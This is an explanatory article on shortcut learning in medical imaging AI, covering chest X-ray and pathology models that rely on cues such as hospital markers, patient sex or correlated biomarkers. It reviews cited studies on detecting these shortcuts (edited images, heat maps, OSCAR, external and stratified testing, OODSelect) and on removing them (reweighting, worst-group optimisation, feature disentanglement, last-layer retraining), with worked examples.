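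An edit like this proves that the network's output depends on the marker in those images. It doesn't show how much of the overall accuracy comes from markers, and it works only for cues that somebody has thought of and can cut out. A scanner's magnetic field strength, for example, affects every pixel and can't be cut out. The team also found that networks could recognise patients' sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals, so shortcuts could also explain part of the performance that remained there. They concluded that only a minority of the original performance reflected signs of covid-19.

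Later studies have extended the idea in two ways. *Mask of Truth* (2025) covered parts of medical images and measured how well networks performed without them. On chest X-rays, this gave strong evidence that the networks used regions irrelevant to the diagnosis. On eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, the same comparison found no sign of a shortcut, although the study's other analyses did not rule out that the networks used the wrong features. *RoentMod* (2026) uses a generative model to alter chest X-rays more realistically than cutting and pasting can. These edits are a clean test only if the generator changes nothing beyond the intended feature that the network can detect.

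### Heat maps

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. Some methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, another common method, combines the activity of a network's later layers with their influence on the output, which gives a coarser map.

Heat maps can suggest what to test. DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted the markers and shoulders that the team later edited. But the maps also highlighted the lungs in some images, and anyone who saw only those could have concluded that the network relied on signs of disease.

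A highlighted region is weak evidence by itself because it shows where a network found something but not which feature it used. *Mask of Truth* gives the example of a network that focuses on the correct part of the eye but might use the wrong feature there. Heat maps also look convincing when there is nothing to find. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) notes that Hill and colleagues' predictions about refried beans came with heat maps of the knee. If a cue is spread over the whole image, no region will stand out.

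Comparing maps from models with known differences is more informative. Bender and colleagues trained networks with different strengths of scanner correlation and averaged each network's maps over a balanced test set. With no correlation, the maps mainly highlighted the middle of the tissue. As the correlation increased, the highlighted area moved towards noisy regions deep in the tissue and above the skin, where there could be no sign of arterial disease.

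Achara and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test called OSCAR. It uses three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to predict the attribute, such as sex. OSCAR divides each image into regions, ranks them by importance on the heat map, and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then checks whether the tested network and the attribute network rank the regions more similarly than the balanced network's ranking would explain.

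This partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92 for the chest X-ray networks trained on strongly skewed data. It fell towards zero as the researchers added training images that broke the link between sex and effusion, while the probe scores changed much less for one of the two types of network. The correlations were also stable across different random starting points when the team retrained networks on celebrity photographs.

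The researchers checked whether OSCAR had found the right regions by reducing the influence of those regions in the finished networks. In the celebrity photographs, where gender was a shortcut for hair colour, this raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%. With randomly shifted maps, that accuracy averaged 21%. On chest X-rays, the same change raised one network's worst-group accuracy only from 26% to 30% and slightly lowered another's. The researchers suspect that signs of sex are spread widely across the chest, partly through the shadow of breast tissue, and that the position of the fluid varies between patients.

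OSCAR needs a recorded attribute, enough data to train a balanced network, and images aligned well enough to compare regions. Any faults in the heat maps also affect its results. Two networks can rank the same regions highly for different reasons, so a high correlation is a good reason to edit those regions and see whether the predictions change.

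## What testing at other hospitals and in subgroups shows

Editing an X-ray can expose a shortcut only if somebody already suspects the cue. Testing the model at a second hospital doesn't require that suspicion, because performance will drop if the shortcut fails there. But performance can also drop for other reasons, and it can hold up because both hospitals have the same misleading pattern.

### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

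Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether networks that read X-rays still work at other hospitals. They believed theirs was the first study to do so. They used 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from hospitals linked to Indiana University. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They kept back 20% of the patients at each of these two sites for internal tests and used the Indiana images only for external tests. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

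| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Performance was significantly worse on external patients in three of five comparisons. The other two tested the single-hospital networks at Indiana, where only 39 X-rays showed pneumonia. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the NIH network ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

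The team also trained a network to recognise where an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 96% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% probability.

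A model trained at a single hospital can have the same problem. A network given Mount Sinai's portable X-rays identified whether each came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so a model could use the department as a shortcut for predicting it. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

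### How pooling two hospitals can create a shortcut

In records from one hospital, the hospital is the same for every patient, so it can't help a model predict anything. It varies once records from two hospitals are pooled. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so knowing the hospital provides about 0.15 bits of information about the label. This is more than three times as much as hair colour provides about hypertension at the invented hospital.

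Pooling the training data barely changed performance within each hospital. The pooled network's AUROC within Mount Sinai was 0.805, almost the same as that of the network trained there alone, and within NIH it scored slightly lower than the NIH network. Its internal AUROC of 0.931 was much higher because that figure also compares patients across the two hospitals. In nearly three quarters of the pairs that make up the pooled AUROC, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH X-ray gets all of those pairs right without using any signs of disease.

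Zech and colleagues tested this rule and found an AUROC of 0.861. The published figures imply that the pooled network ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly, the same share as the rule.

To test directly whether networks exploit such differences, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The second column below follows from the pneumonia rates alone.

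| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC from knowing only the hospital | Internal AUROC | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Networks trained on unequal rates did better than the balanced network on internal tests and seemed to do worse at Indiana. The internal results are strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The harm at Indiana is less certain because there were only 39 cases there, and the confidence interval for the worst result (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819).

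Pooling may still help, even though the pooled network's internal score badly overstated how well it would do elsewhere. The network trained on all the NIH and Mount Sinai images had a higher AUROC at Indiana than either single-hospital network, although the confidence intervals overlap here too.

*When More is Less* (2023) tested the effect of adding a second hospital's data to a model's training set, using four public chest X-ray datasets and nine labels. In 43% of settings, the model trained on two hospitals' data had lower worst-group accuracy across both hospitals than a model trained on one, even though the added data made the training set more similar to the test set. A developer therefore can't assume that a second hospital's data will help, although in most settings it didn't lower worst-group accuracy.

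### Other reasons for a drop

A model can do worse at a new hospital without having used any shortcut. The invented hospital's true-diet model, for example, ignores hair colour and gives every patient a risk of either 60% or 20%. Its AUROC could still fall for at least three reasons:

| What differs at the new hospital | AUROC | Rate of recorded hypertension, salty diet and other diets |
|---|---|---|
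| Nothing | 0.708 | 60% and 20% |
| 90% of patients eat a salty diet, not 50% | 0.573 | 60% and 20% |
| Staff record the wrong diagnosis for 20% of patients | 0.622 | 56% and 32% |
| Diet comes from the questionnaire that is right 80% of the time | 0.625 | 52% and 28% |

The largest drop comes from a change in the patient mix. When nearly everyone eats a salty diet, diet does little to separate sick patients from healthy ones, but the model's probabilities are still correct. A developer can detect this by checking whether patients with a predicted risk of 60% still have hypertension 60% of the time. The check fails in the last two rows, where the labels differ or the measurements are cruder. It would also fail for a shortcut, so a failed check doesn't show which of these caused the drop.

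Zech and colleagues' data had all three kinds of difference. Most Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The Mount Sinai labels were also looser, since an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Equipment varied even within Mount Sinai. The researchers say they couldn't fully separate the effects of these differences.

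Outside medicine, *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) found that much of the drop in accuracy on new image datasets came from a larger share of confusing pictures, whose features the network associated with several classes or with the wrong one. Shortcuts may still contribute to the drop, because a misleading background can make a picture confusing.

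Comparing an imported model with one trained at the new hospital helps show how well it transfers. The Mount Sinai network's AUROC fell by 0.085 at NIH, from 0.802 to 0.717. The NIH network reached only 0.750 on the same patients, so more than half of the drop may have occurred because the NIH images were harder to classify or had less reliable labels. The NIH network lost only 0.055 when it moved to Mount Sinai, but it scored 0.107 below the local network there. The size of a drop is therefore a poor measure of how badly a model transfers. Comparison with a local model is also imperfect, because the Mount Sinai network had ten times as many pneumonia cases to learn from, and a local model can learn local shortcuts.

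Differences between hospitals can also raise a model's score on outside data. Zech and colleagues point out that a model trained and tested on carelessly labelled images might do better on an external set if a doctor had chosen clear examples of sick and healthy patients for that set.

### When both hospitals have the same pattern

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung often show a tube as well. A network could learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the edge of the lung. Because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, testing the network at another hospital might not reveal the problem. The network could miss a collapsed lung in a patient who had just arrived at the emergency department and did not yet have a tube.

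Portable scanners could have a similar effect, since many hospitals use them for patients too ill to move. Zech and colleagues warn that models using such features may generalise well but have little clinical value. Testing at another hospital in the same salty-diet region would also fail to reveal the hair-colour shortcut.

Testing patients with and without a chest tube separately would solve the problem at either hospital. In this method, called stratified testing, the developer divides test patients into groups (strata) by an attribute and measures performance in each. Patients in a group all have the same value of the attribute, so the model can't use it to rank them.

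### Accuracy on the line

In stratified testing, someone has to choose the groups. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead searched for groups of patients on whom models fail, without using any recorded attributes.

When researchers test many models on both familiar and new data, the models that do better on one usually do better on the other. Researchers call this "accuracy on the line" because the models' scores fall roughly along a straight line on a graph. Many took it as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare, since a model that gained accuracy on familiar data by using a shortcut should lose accuracy on new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (2022) reported exceptions and questioned the common practice of choosing a model by its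 performance on familiar data.

Salaudeen and colleagues suspected that the pattern could hold on average but reverse for many patients. In their chest X-ray experiment, they trained 1,800 networks on four public collections to distinguish X-rays with any abnormal finding from those with none. They tested the networks on 71,433 images from a hospital outside those collections and recorded which ones each network classified correctly.

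Their method, OODSelect, then looks for a set of *S* new images on which the networks that did best at home do worst. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the program gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

corr(home accuracy, accuracy on the selected images) + λ(*S* − number selected)²

The first term is the correlation across networks, after a standard transformation of the accuracies. The second penalizes selections in which the number of images is far from *S*. The researchers used 60% of the networks for this search, 20% to choose its settings, and the remaining 20% to measure the correlations below.

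| Number of X-rays | Selected by OODSelect | Selected at random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| All 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The last column distinguishes shortcuts from images that are simply hard. An image that nearly every network misclassifies reveals little about whether good networks do worse than poor ones, so a set of such images should have a correlation near zero. Sets of up to 1,000 of the hardest X-rays did. Some larger sets had moderately negative correlations, but none were nearly as negative as those OODSelect found at the same size. Difficulty alone therefore does not explain the chest X-ray result.

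The researchers counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The largest reversed set contained about 75% of the chest X-rays, 25% and 40% of the tissue images from two hospitals in a cancer dataset, and 6% of a collection of drawings. In Jarvis (2026), *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, says that the model that performs best on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data".

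That summary is too strong, because a correlation of −0.46 means only that networks with higher home accuracy tended to do worse on those X-rays. The paper also reports rank correlations, which a few unusual networks can't distort as easily. The rank correlation is still negative for the largest chest X-ray set (−0.32), but it is positive for the 6% of drawings (0.35) and for the 40% of tissue images from one hospital (0.28), so those two reversals may depend on a small number of networks.

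In the chest X-ray data, networks that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) and those with an enlarged heart or central chest area. The selected images also differed from the full collection in patients' sex and race and in how often they showed support devices. Not all the differences were large, and one pleural label applied to 68% of the selected set and 61% of the full one. These differences suggest where to look for the patterns the networks were using, but they don't identify those patterns.

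### Whether the search can manufacture a failing group

A search through enough patients can produce an impressive failure from random errors. Suppose model A is right for 80% of 1,000 patients and model B for 70%, and their mistakes have nothing to do with each other:

| | Patients |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 560 |
| Only A right | 240 |
| Only B right | 140 |
| Both wrong | 60 |

Removing the 240 patients for whom only A is right leaves 760. B is right for 700 of them, or 92%, and A for 560, or 74%. Somebody could then report that A, the better model overall, is worse for 76% of patients, although neither model uses a shortcut. But B does better than A for only 140 people in this group. The other 620 have the same result under both models and only make the group look larger.

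Salaudeen and colleagues partly guard against this by measuring the correlation on networks not used in the search. Random mistakes by A and B would not recur in new networks. The reversal also persisted, though less strongly, when the final test used networks with a different type of architecture from those used in the search. The networks therefore share real weaknesses on the selected images. But the 75% figure could still include many images on which good and poor networks perform alike, as in the invented example.

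The team held out networks but not patients, so the experiment doesn't show that the same failure would occur in a new group of patients. It also doesn't prove that shortcuts caused the failure. If some labels were wrong, for instance, the predictions of better networks would match them less often, and those networks would appear to do worse. However, vision-language models not trained for the task showed a strong positive correlation (0.94) on selected chest X-rays. This is some evidence against the explanation, because wrong labels should have lowered the better models' scores there too. The researchers caution that the result doesn't make those models robust, since neither set of X-rays came from data the team had trained them on, and their earlier training may have included both sets.

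A sensible next step would be to describe the selected group by a recorded condition, such as pleural disease, and then test the networks on new patients who have it. If the better networks did worse again, the result could not be an artifact of the search.

### A correlated signal that is real biology

Cancer biomarkers are harder to dismiss as irrelevant to disease than scanners or hospital markers, because many biomarkers are biologically related. Laboratories test tumours for biomarkers such as gene mutations to help doctors choose a treatment, and researchers hope models can predict them more cheaply from ordinary microscope images of stained tissue. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such models recognise the intended biomarker or others that occur with it. The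 study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

In colorectal cancer, for example, a mutation in the BRAF gene often occurs in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. In an invented dataset, 100 of 200 tumours with MSI have the mutation, compared with 40 of 800 tumours without MSI. One model recognises MSI perfectly but can't detect the mutation itself. Another detects the mutation directly, with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% in both groups.

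| What the model detects | AUROC for BRAF, all tumours | Tumours with MSI | Tumours without MSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only MSI | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| BRAF itself | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

We can distinguish the two models by their results within each group, but not by their overall AUROC. Dawood and colleagues tested real models this way and found that accuracy varied substantially with the status of related biomarkers. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that accuracy "fell substantially" within groups such as tumours with MSI.

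They also stratified by grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal a tumour looks. Figures from the team's replies to reviewers, in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* (2026), include these AUROCs:

| Biomarker and patients | All grades | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen receptor, 717 White patients with breast cancer | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |
| TP53 mutation, endometrial cancer, original dataset | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
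| TP53 mutation, endometrial cancer, external dataset | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |

Reviewers asked whether population differences or the choice of model explained the results. The team repeated the breast cancer analysis in White patients alone and found the same pattern. The endometrial results come from a simple classifier the team added to test the choice of model, using features from TITAN, a foundation model pretrained on 330,000 tissue slides. Training one network to predict several biomarkers together didn't remove the problem either.

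A lower AUROC within a grade doesn't prove that a model failed to use an available sign of the biomarker. Tumours of one grade look more alike, and the sign may be weaker in some grades. When the team trained separate breast cancer models within each grade, the AUROC for TP53 was about 0.73, compared with 0.84 for a model trained on all grades together. The AUROC was therefore lower even for models that couldn't use differences in grade, though they were also trained on fewer patients. But 0.73 is well above chance, so the images contained some information about TP53 beyond the grade, whether from the mutation or from something else associated with it.

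One TP53 model had an AUROC of 0.70 for high-grade endometrial tumours in the original dataset but 0.36 in the external one, which is worse than guessing. In Nature Biomedical Engineering, the team attributes the drop to TP53 mutations being more frequent in high-grade tumours in the first dataset and less frequent in the second. This explanation seems incomplete, because a change in mutation frequency within one grade does not by itself change the AUROC for that grade. The link between the mutation and some other feature may have differed between the datasets, or there may have been too few tumours for a reliable estimate.

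Differences in laboratory methods could also contribute to such drops in accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* notes that laboratories determined MSI by staining proteins for some datasets and by testing DNA for others. The two methods sometimes give different results for the same tumour, so a model can lose accuracy on a new dataset even if it analyses the tissue equally well.

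Small subgroups are a problem for any stratified test, especially if developers also use the results to choose a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes groups with only two validation examples. If developers try enough training settings, one model may classify both examples correctly by luck and still do poorly on new patients from the same group.

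A simpler test is to compare a model with something doctors already know. The University of Warwick reports that models scored just over 80% for certain biomarkers, while predictions based only on the pathologist's grade scored about 75%. This shows that most of the models' reported performance could be achieved without a neural network. It doesn't prove that the models relied on grade, since two methods can reach similar scores using different information.

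Whether the link between MSI and BRAF counts as spurious depends on how the model is used. The link comes from the biology of colorectal cancer, so it should be more stable between hospitals than a scanner setting. A hospital could reasonably use it to decide which tumours to test for BRAF first, as long as it still tested the others. Choosing a treatment is different, because MSI makes patients candidates for immunotherapy, while the BRAF mutation calls for drugs that target its effects. In the invented example, the model that detects only MSI would wrongly assign the mutation to 100 tumours and miss it in 40. If the hospital already tested every tumour for MSI and used the model only on those with MSI, its predictions about BRAF would be no better than guesses.

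## Removing a shortcut

Once developers know that a model relies on a shortcut, they can change the training data, the training method or the finished model. Most methods require a record of the attribute behind the shortcut for every training patient. Rebalancing the data, one of the simplest methods, often works nearly as well as more elaborate ones in direct comparisons, but it can introduce a new error.

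### Deleting the attribute and adding hospitals

The obvious first step is to delete the attribute. This makes the model slightly less accurate at the invented hospital, but it no longer misses every fair-haired patient with hypertension at the second hospital.

Deleting a column works less well if another column carries similar information. Suppose the records include eye colour, and 90% of patients have either dark eyes and dark hair or light eyes and fair hair, whatever their diet. Hypertension would then affect 49.6% of dark-eyed patients and 30.4% of light-eyed ones. A model without the hair-colour column could still use this 19-point gap, compared with the original 24 points. Removing cues from images is harder still, as the failed attempts with knee X-rays showed.

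Adding records from other hospitals helps only if the link between hair colour and diet is different there. Pooling the home hospital's 1,000 patients with 1,000 from the second hospital, where the two are unrelated, would halve the gap to 12 points. Adding the third hospital, where the link is reversed, would remove the gap. But adding a hospital from the same salty-diet region would leave it at 24 points. If the new hospital had a different rate of hypertension, the model could learn to use the hospital itself as a shortcut, as happened with Zech and colleagues' pneumonia data.

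### Reweighting and its overshoot

Reweighting makes some patients count more than others in the training loss, so that the attribute and the label appear unrelated. Each patient's weight is

weight = P(hair colour) × P(diagnosis) / P(hair colour and diagnosis)

Dark-haired patients with hypertension make up 26% of the home hospital's records. If hair colour and hypertension were unrelated, these patients would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, so each of them gets a weight of 0.20/0.26 = 0.77.

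| Group | Patients | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark hair, hypertension | 260 | 0.77 | 200 |
| Dark hair, no hypertension | 240 | 1.25 | 300 |
| Fair hair, hypertension | 140 | 1.43 | 200 |
| Fair hair, no hypertension | 360 | 0.83 | 300 |

In the weighted data, 40% of patients have hypertension whatever their hair colour. A model given only hair colour would assign everybody a probability of 0.40, which is the best it could do at the second hospital. The result is different for a model that also has the questionnaire answer:

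| Hair and answer | Rate at home | Rate after reweighting | Rate at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, "salty" | 57.6% | 45.6% | 52% |
| Fair, "salty" | 40.0% | 53.3% | 52% |
| Dark, "not salty" | 40.0% | 29.1% | 28% |
| Fair, "not salty" | 22.4% | 33.0% | 28% |

After reweighting, dark hair seems to protect against hypertension. Dark-haired patients still report a salty diet about twice as often as fair-haired ones (66% against 34% of the weighted patients), which should give them a higher overall rate of hypertension. The weights force the two groups' overall rates to be equal, which is possible only if dark-haired patients have a lower rate than fair-haired patients who gave the same answer. The questionnaire already accounts for part of the 24-point gap, but reweighting removes all of it, so the model corrects for that part twice.

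The overshoot is worse if the model has each patient's true diet. Such a model ignores hair colour without weights, but with them it learns a risk, for patients on a salty diet, of 48% if they have dark hair and 72% if they have fair hair.

At the second hospital, reweighting the model that uses the answer and hair colour raises its AUROC from 0.594 to 0.625. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the reweighted model flags only fair-haired patients who answered "salty". It therefore catches 65% of the fair-haired patients with hypertension and none of the dark-haired ones, the exact reverse of the unweighted model.

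Reweighting by attribute and diagnosis avoids this error if the attribute is unrelated to the other features among patients with the same diagnosis. That isn't true here, because 75% of dark-haired patients with hypertension answered "salty", compared with 46% of fair-haired ones. A scanner setting might come closer to meeting this condition if the hospital doesn't send different kinds of patients to different scanners.

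If the hospital knows why the attribute and the disease are linked, it can balance the attribute against that cause instead. Everybody from the salty-diet town eats salty food, so the developer could use patients' home towns to set the weights without giving the town to the model. Dark-haired patients from the town and fair-haired patients from elsewhere would get a weight of 0.625, and everyone else would get 2.5. The rates would then be 52% for "salty" and 28% for "not salty" whatever the patient's hair colour, just as at the second hospital. The estimates would be less precise, however, because only 200 patients would account for half the total weight.

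Subsampling 100 patients from each combination of hair colour and town would also give the right rates, but would use only 400 of the 1,000 records. Sagawa and colleagues found that subsampling can still work better than weighting for very large networks.

Developers can also create the missing examples. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) used an image generator to redraw chest X-rays as if taken from a different view. Models trained with these added images relied less on the view when detecting fluid around the lungs (effusion), and were no worse at detecting it. The researchers tested the models on images from a different generator, so that a model could not do well just by learning the first generator's artifacts.

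### Changing the training objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group of exceptions has little influence. Worst-group optimisation divides patients into groups by attribute and diagnosis, and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise the largest of *L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₖ

where *L*ₖ is the average loss in group *k*. The best-known version is Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation). At the invented hospital it would have four groups, including fair-haired patients with hypertension.

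Adversarial removal tries to make the attribute unrecognisable in the network's internal features. Two classifiers use the same features, one to predict the disease and the other to predict the attribute. Training adjusts the features to minimise

*L*(disease) − λ*L*(attribute)

Because of the minus sign, training favors features that make the attribute harder to predict, while the attribute classifier is trained to predict it better. λ sets the weight of the removal relative to predicting the disease.

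Feature disentanglement keeps the attribute but separates it from the disease. The network divides its features into two parts, *z*₁ for predicting the disease and *z*₂ for predicting the attribute. Training minimises

½[*L*(disease) + *L*(attribute)] + λ*D*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

where *D* is a penalty for dependence between the two parts. All three methods need the attribute for every training patient, as reweighting does.

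### A benchmark with one known shortcut

In February 2026, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compared ten training set-ups, including three versions of the penalty *D*. The distance correlation version measures whether images that are far apart in one part of the features are also far apart in the other. The mutual information version trains an extra network to estimate how much information the two parts share. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) version compares the distributions of values in the two parts.

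The researchers used three public datasets:

- **Handwritten digits:** the task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9, and the shortcut was the thickness of the stroke.
- **Chest X-rays:** the task was to detect effusion, and the shortcut was the patient's sex.
- **Eye scans:** the task was to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and the shortcut was an artificial filter that imitated noise from the scanner.

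They selected training images so that 95% fitted the shortcut pattern, with equal numbers in each class. To rebalance the data, they repeated images from the rare combinations. They trained each set-up five times on different parts of the data, then tested it on images with no link between shortcut and label and on images with the link reversed. The table gives average AUROCs and how often a simple classifier could recognise a patient's sex from the features meant for effusion (guessing would be right 50% of the time).

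| Method | Digits, reversed | X-rays, no link | X-rays, reversed | Eye scans, reversed | Sex recognised | Minutes to train on X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% | 8 |
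| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |
| Mutual information + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% | 23 |
| MMD | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% | 5 |
| MMD + rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% | 1 |

The researchers recommend combining distance correlation with rebalancing. The combination did best or nearly best on every dataset and trained quickly. On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did almost as well (0.84 compared with 0.85), and the difference was much smaller than the variation between training runs. The combination had a clearer advantage on the eye scans, where its results also varied less. Mutual information worked well without rebalancing but was slow, taking 501 minutes to train on the digits, compared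 with one minute for ordinary training.

MMD did poorly, and the researchers think this may be because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that MMD, as they used it, penalises differences between the distributions of the two parts, not dependence between the parts. The penalty could be zero even if both parts contained exactly the same information.

The methods helped more when the link was stronger. On the digits, no method helped much until more than 85% of the training images fitted the pattern. On the eye scans, clear gains began at about 90%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. The link between hair colour and hypertension is much weaker than these, so the methods might help little at the invented hospital.

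On the original eye scans, none of which had the artificial filter, every method had an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99. A developer who tested the methods only on those scans would have seen no sign of a shortcut.

### Several shortcuts at once

Real data can contain several shortcuts. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, extended the mutual information method to handle them together. Their network has one part for the main task and one for each attribute, and training minimises

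γ₀*L*(main task) + γ₁*L*(attribute 1) + … + γₙ*L*(attribute *n*) + λ × mutual information

The last term measures the information that the main part shares with all the attribute parts combined, so the method needs only one estimate however many attributes there are. The weights γ change during training to stop easy attributes from dominating.

In one experiment, the task was to classify brain scans by whether the person was under 51 or over 57. The shortcuts were the person's sex and which of two large studies the scan came from. In another, the task was to detect effusion on chest X-rays, with sex and age as shortcuts. In both experiments, each shortcut agreed with the correct label in 90% of the training images in each class. The table gives accuracy.

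| Method | Brain scans, reversed | Brain scans, no link | X-rays, reversed | X-rays, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2% | 70.2% | 42.6% | 64.0% |
| Rebalancing | 81.9% | 87.3% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| Distance correlation | 41.7% | 73.4% | 42.2% | 69.0% |
| Earlier method for one shortcut | 45.7% | 58.9% | 51.0% | 71.4% |
| MIMM-X | 82.8% | 82.6% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

MIMM-X clearly beat every method except rebalancing, which scored within a point of it on the reversed tests and was more accurate on brain scans with no link. Its main advantage over rebalancing is that it takes less computation, because rebalancing repeats rare combinations and so more than tripled the number of brain scans used in training. But MIMM-X needs careful tuning. Without the changing weights, its accuracy on the reversed brain scans was no higher than 54%. The team didn't test distance correlation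 together with rebalancing, the combination recommended in the February 2026 benchmark.

In a third experiment, which was closer to ordinary data, the researchers planted a link with sex but left age and other lung diseases as they naturally occurred. On the reversed X-rays, MIMM-X was 70.2% accurate, rebalancing 69.4% and ordinary training 57.4%.

### Retraining the last layer

A developer may be able to correct a trained network without starting again by using last-layer retraining, which keeps the network's features and replaces only the final layer that combines them into a prediction. This can work because the network has often learned the signs of disease as well as the shortcut, but the final layer gives the shortcut too much weight. In the standard version, deep feature reweighting, developers train the new layer on held-out examples with equal numbers from every group, so they need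 to know the shortcut attribute only for this smaller set.

Earlier researchers had found that retraining a model's last layer on held-out data helped even when that data was as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, using photographs and text. Retraining gave a large improvement when the groups were better balanced in the held-out set than in the training set, and none when the balance was the same. Some versions that need no group labels balance the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the original model got wrong. The experiments didn't support the researchers' first hypothesis, that features cluster too tightly during ordinary training.

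Last-layer retraining therefore succeeds mainly because it rebalances the data, so it can also overcorrect. If the invented hospital retrained its model's final layer on equal numbers of patients from each combination of hair colour and diagnosis, dark hair would again seem to protect against hypertension.

### Learning from a cleaner task or dataset

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, used last-layer retraining differently. They trained a network on a related diagnosis that was not linked to the attribute, froze its features, and trained only a new final layer on the skewed data. They chose this over resampling because they doubted that resampling would work across many hospitals, where developers may have too little data or not know how common the disease is.

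Their main dataset covered 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. The first diagnosis was pneumonia and the second was heart failure. Clinicians look for fluid in the lungs when diagnosing either condition, so some features should be useful for both. To test the method, the researchers made an attribute correlate perfectly with heart failure in the training data but not in the test data.

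When the attribute was age 63 or older, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.77) and the new method gave 0.84 (0.73 to 0.92). The new method also did better than ordinary training when the attribute was sex, body mass index, race or having a pacemaker. The test set had only 111 patients, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

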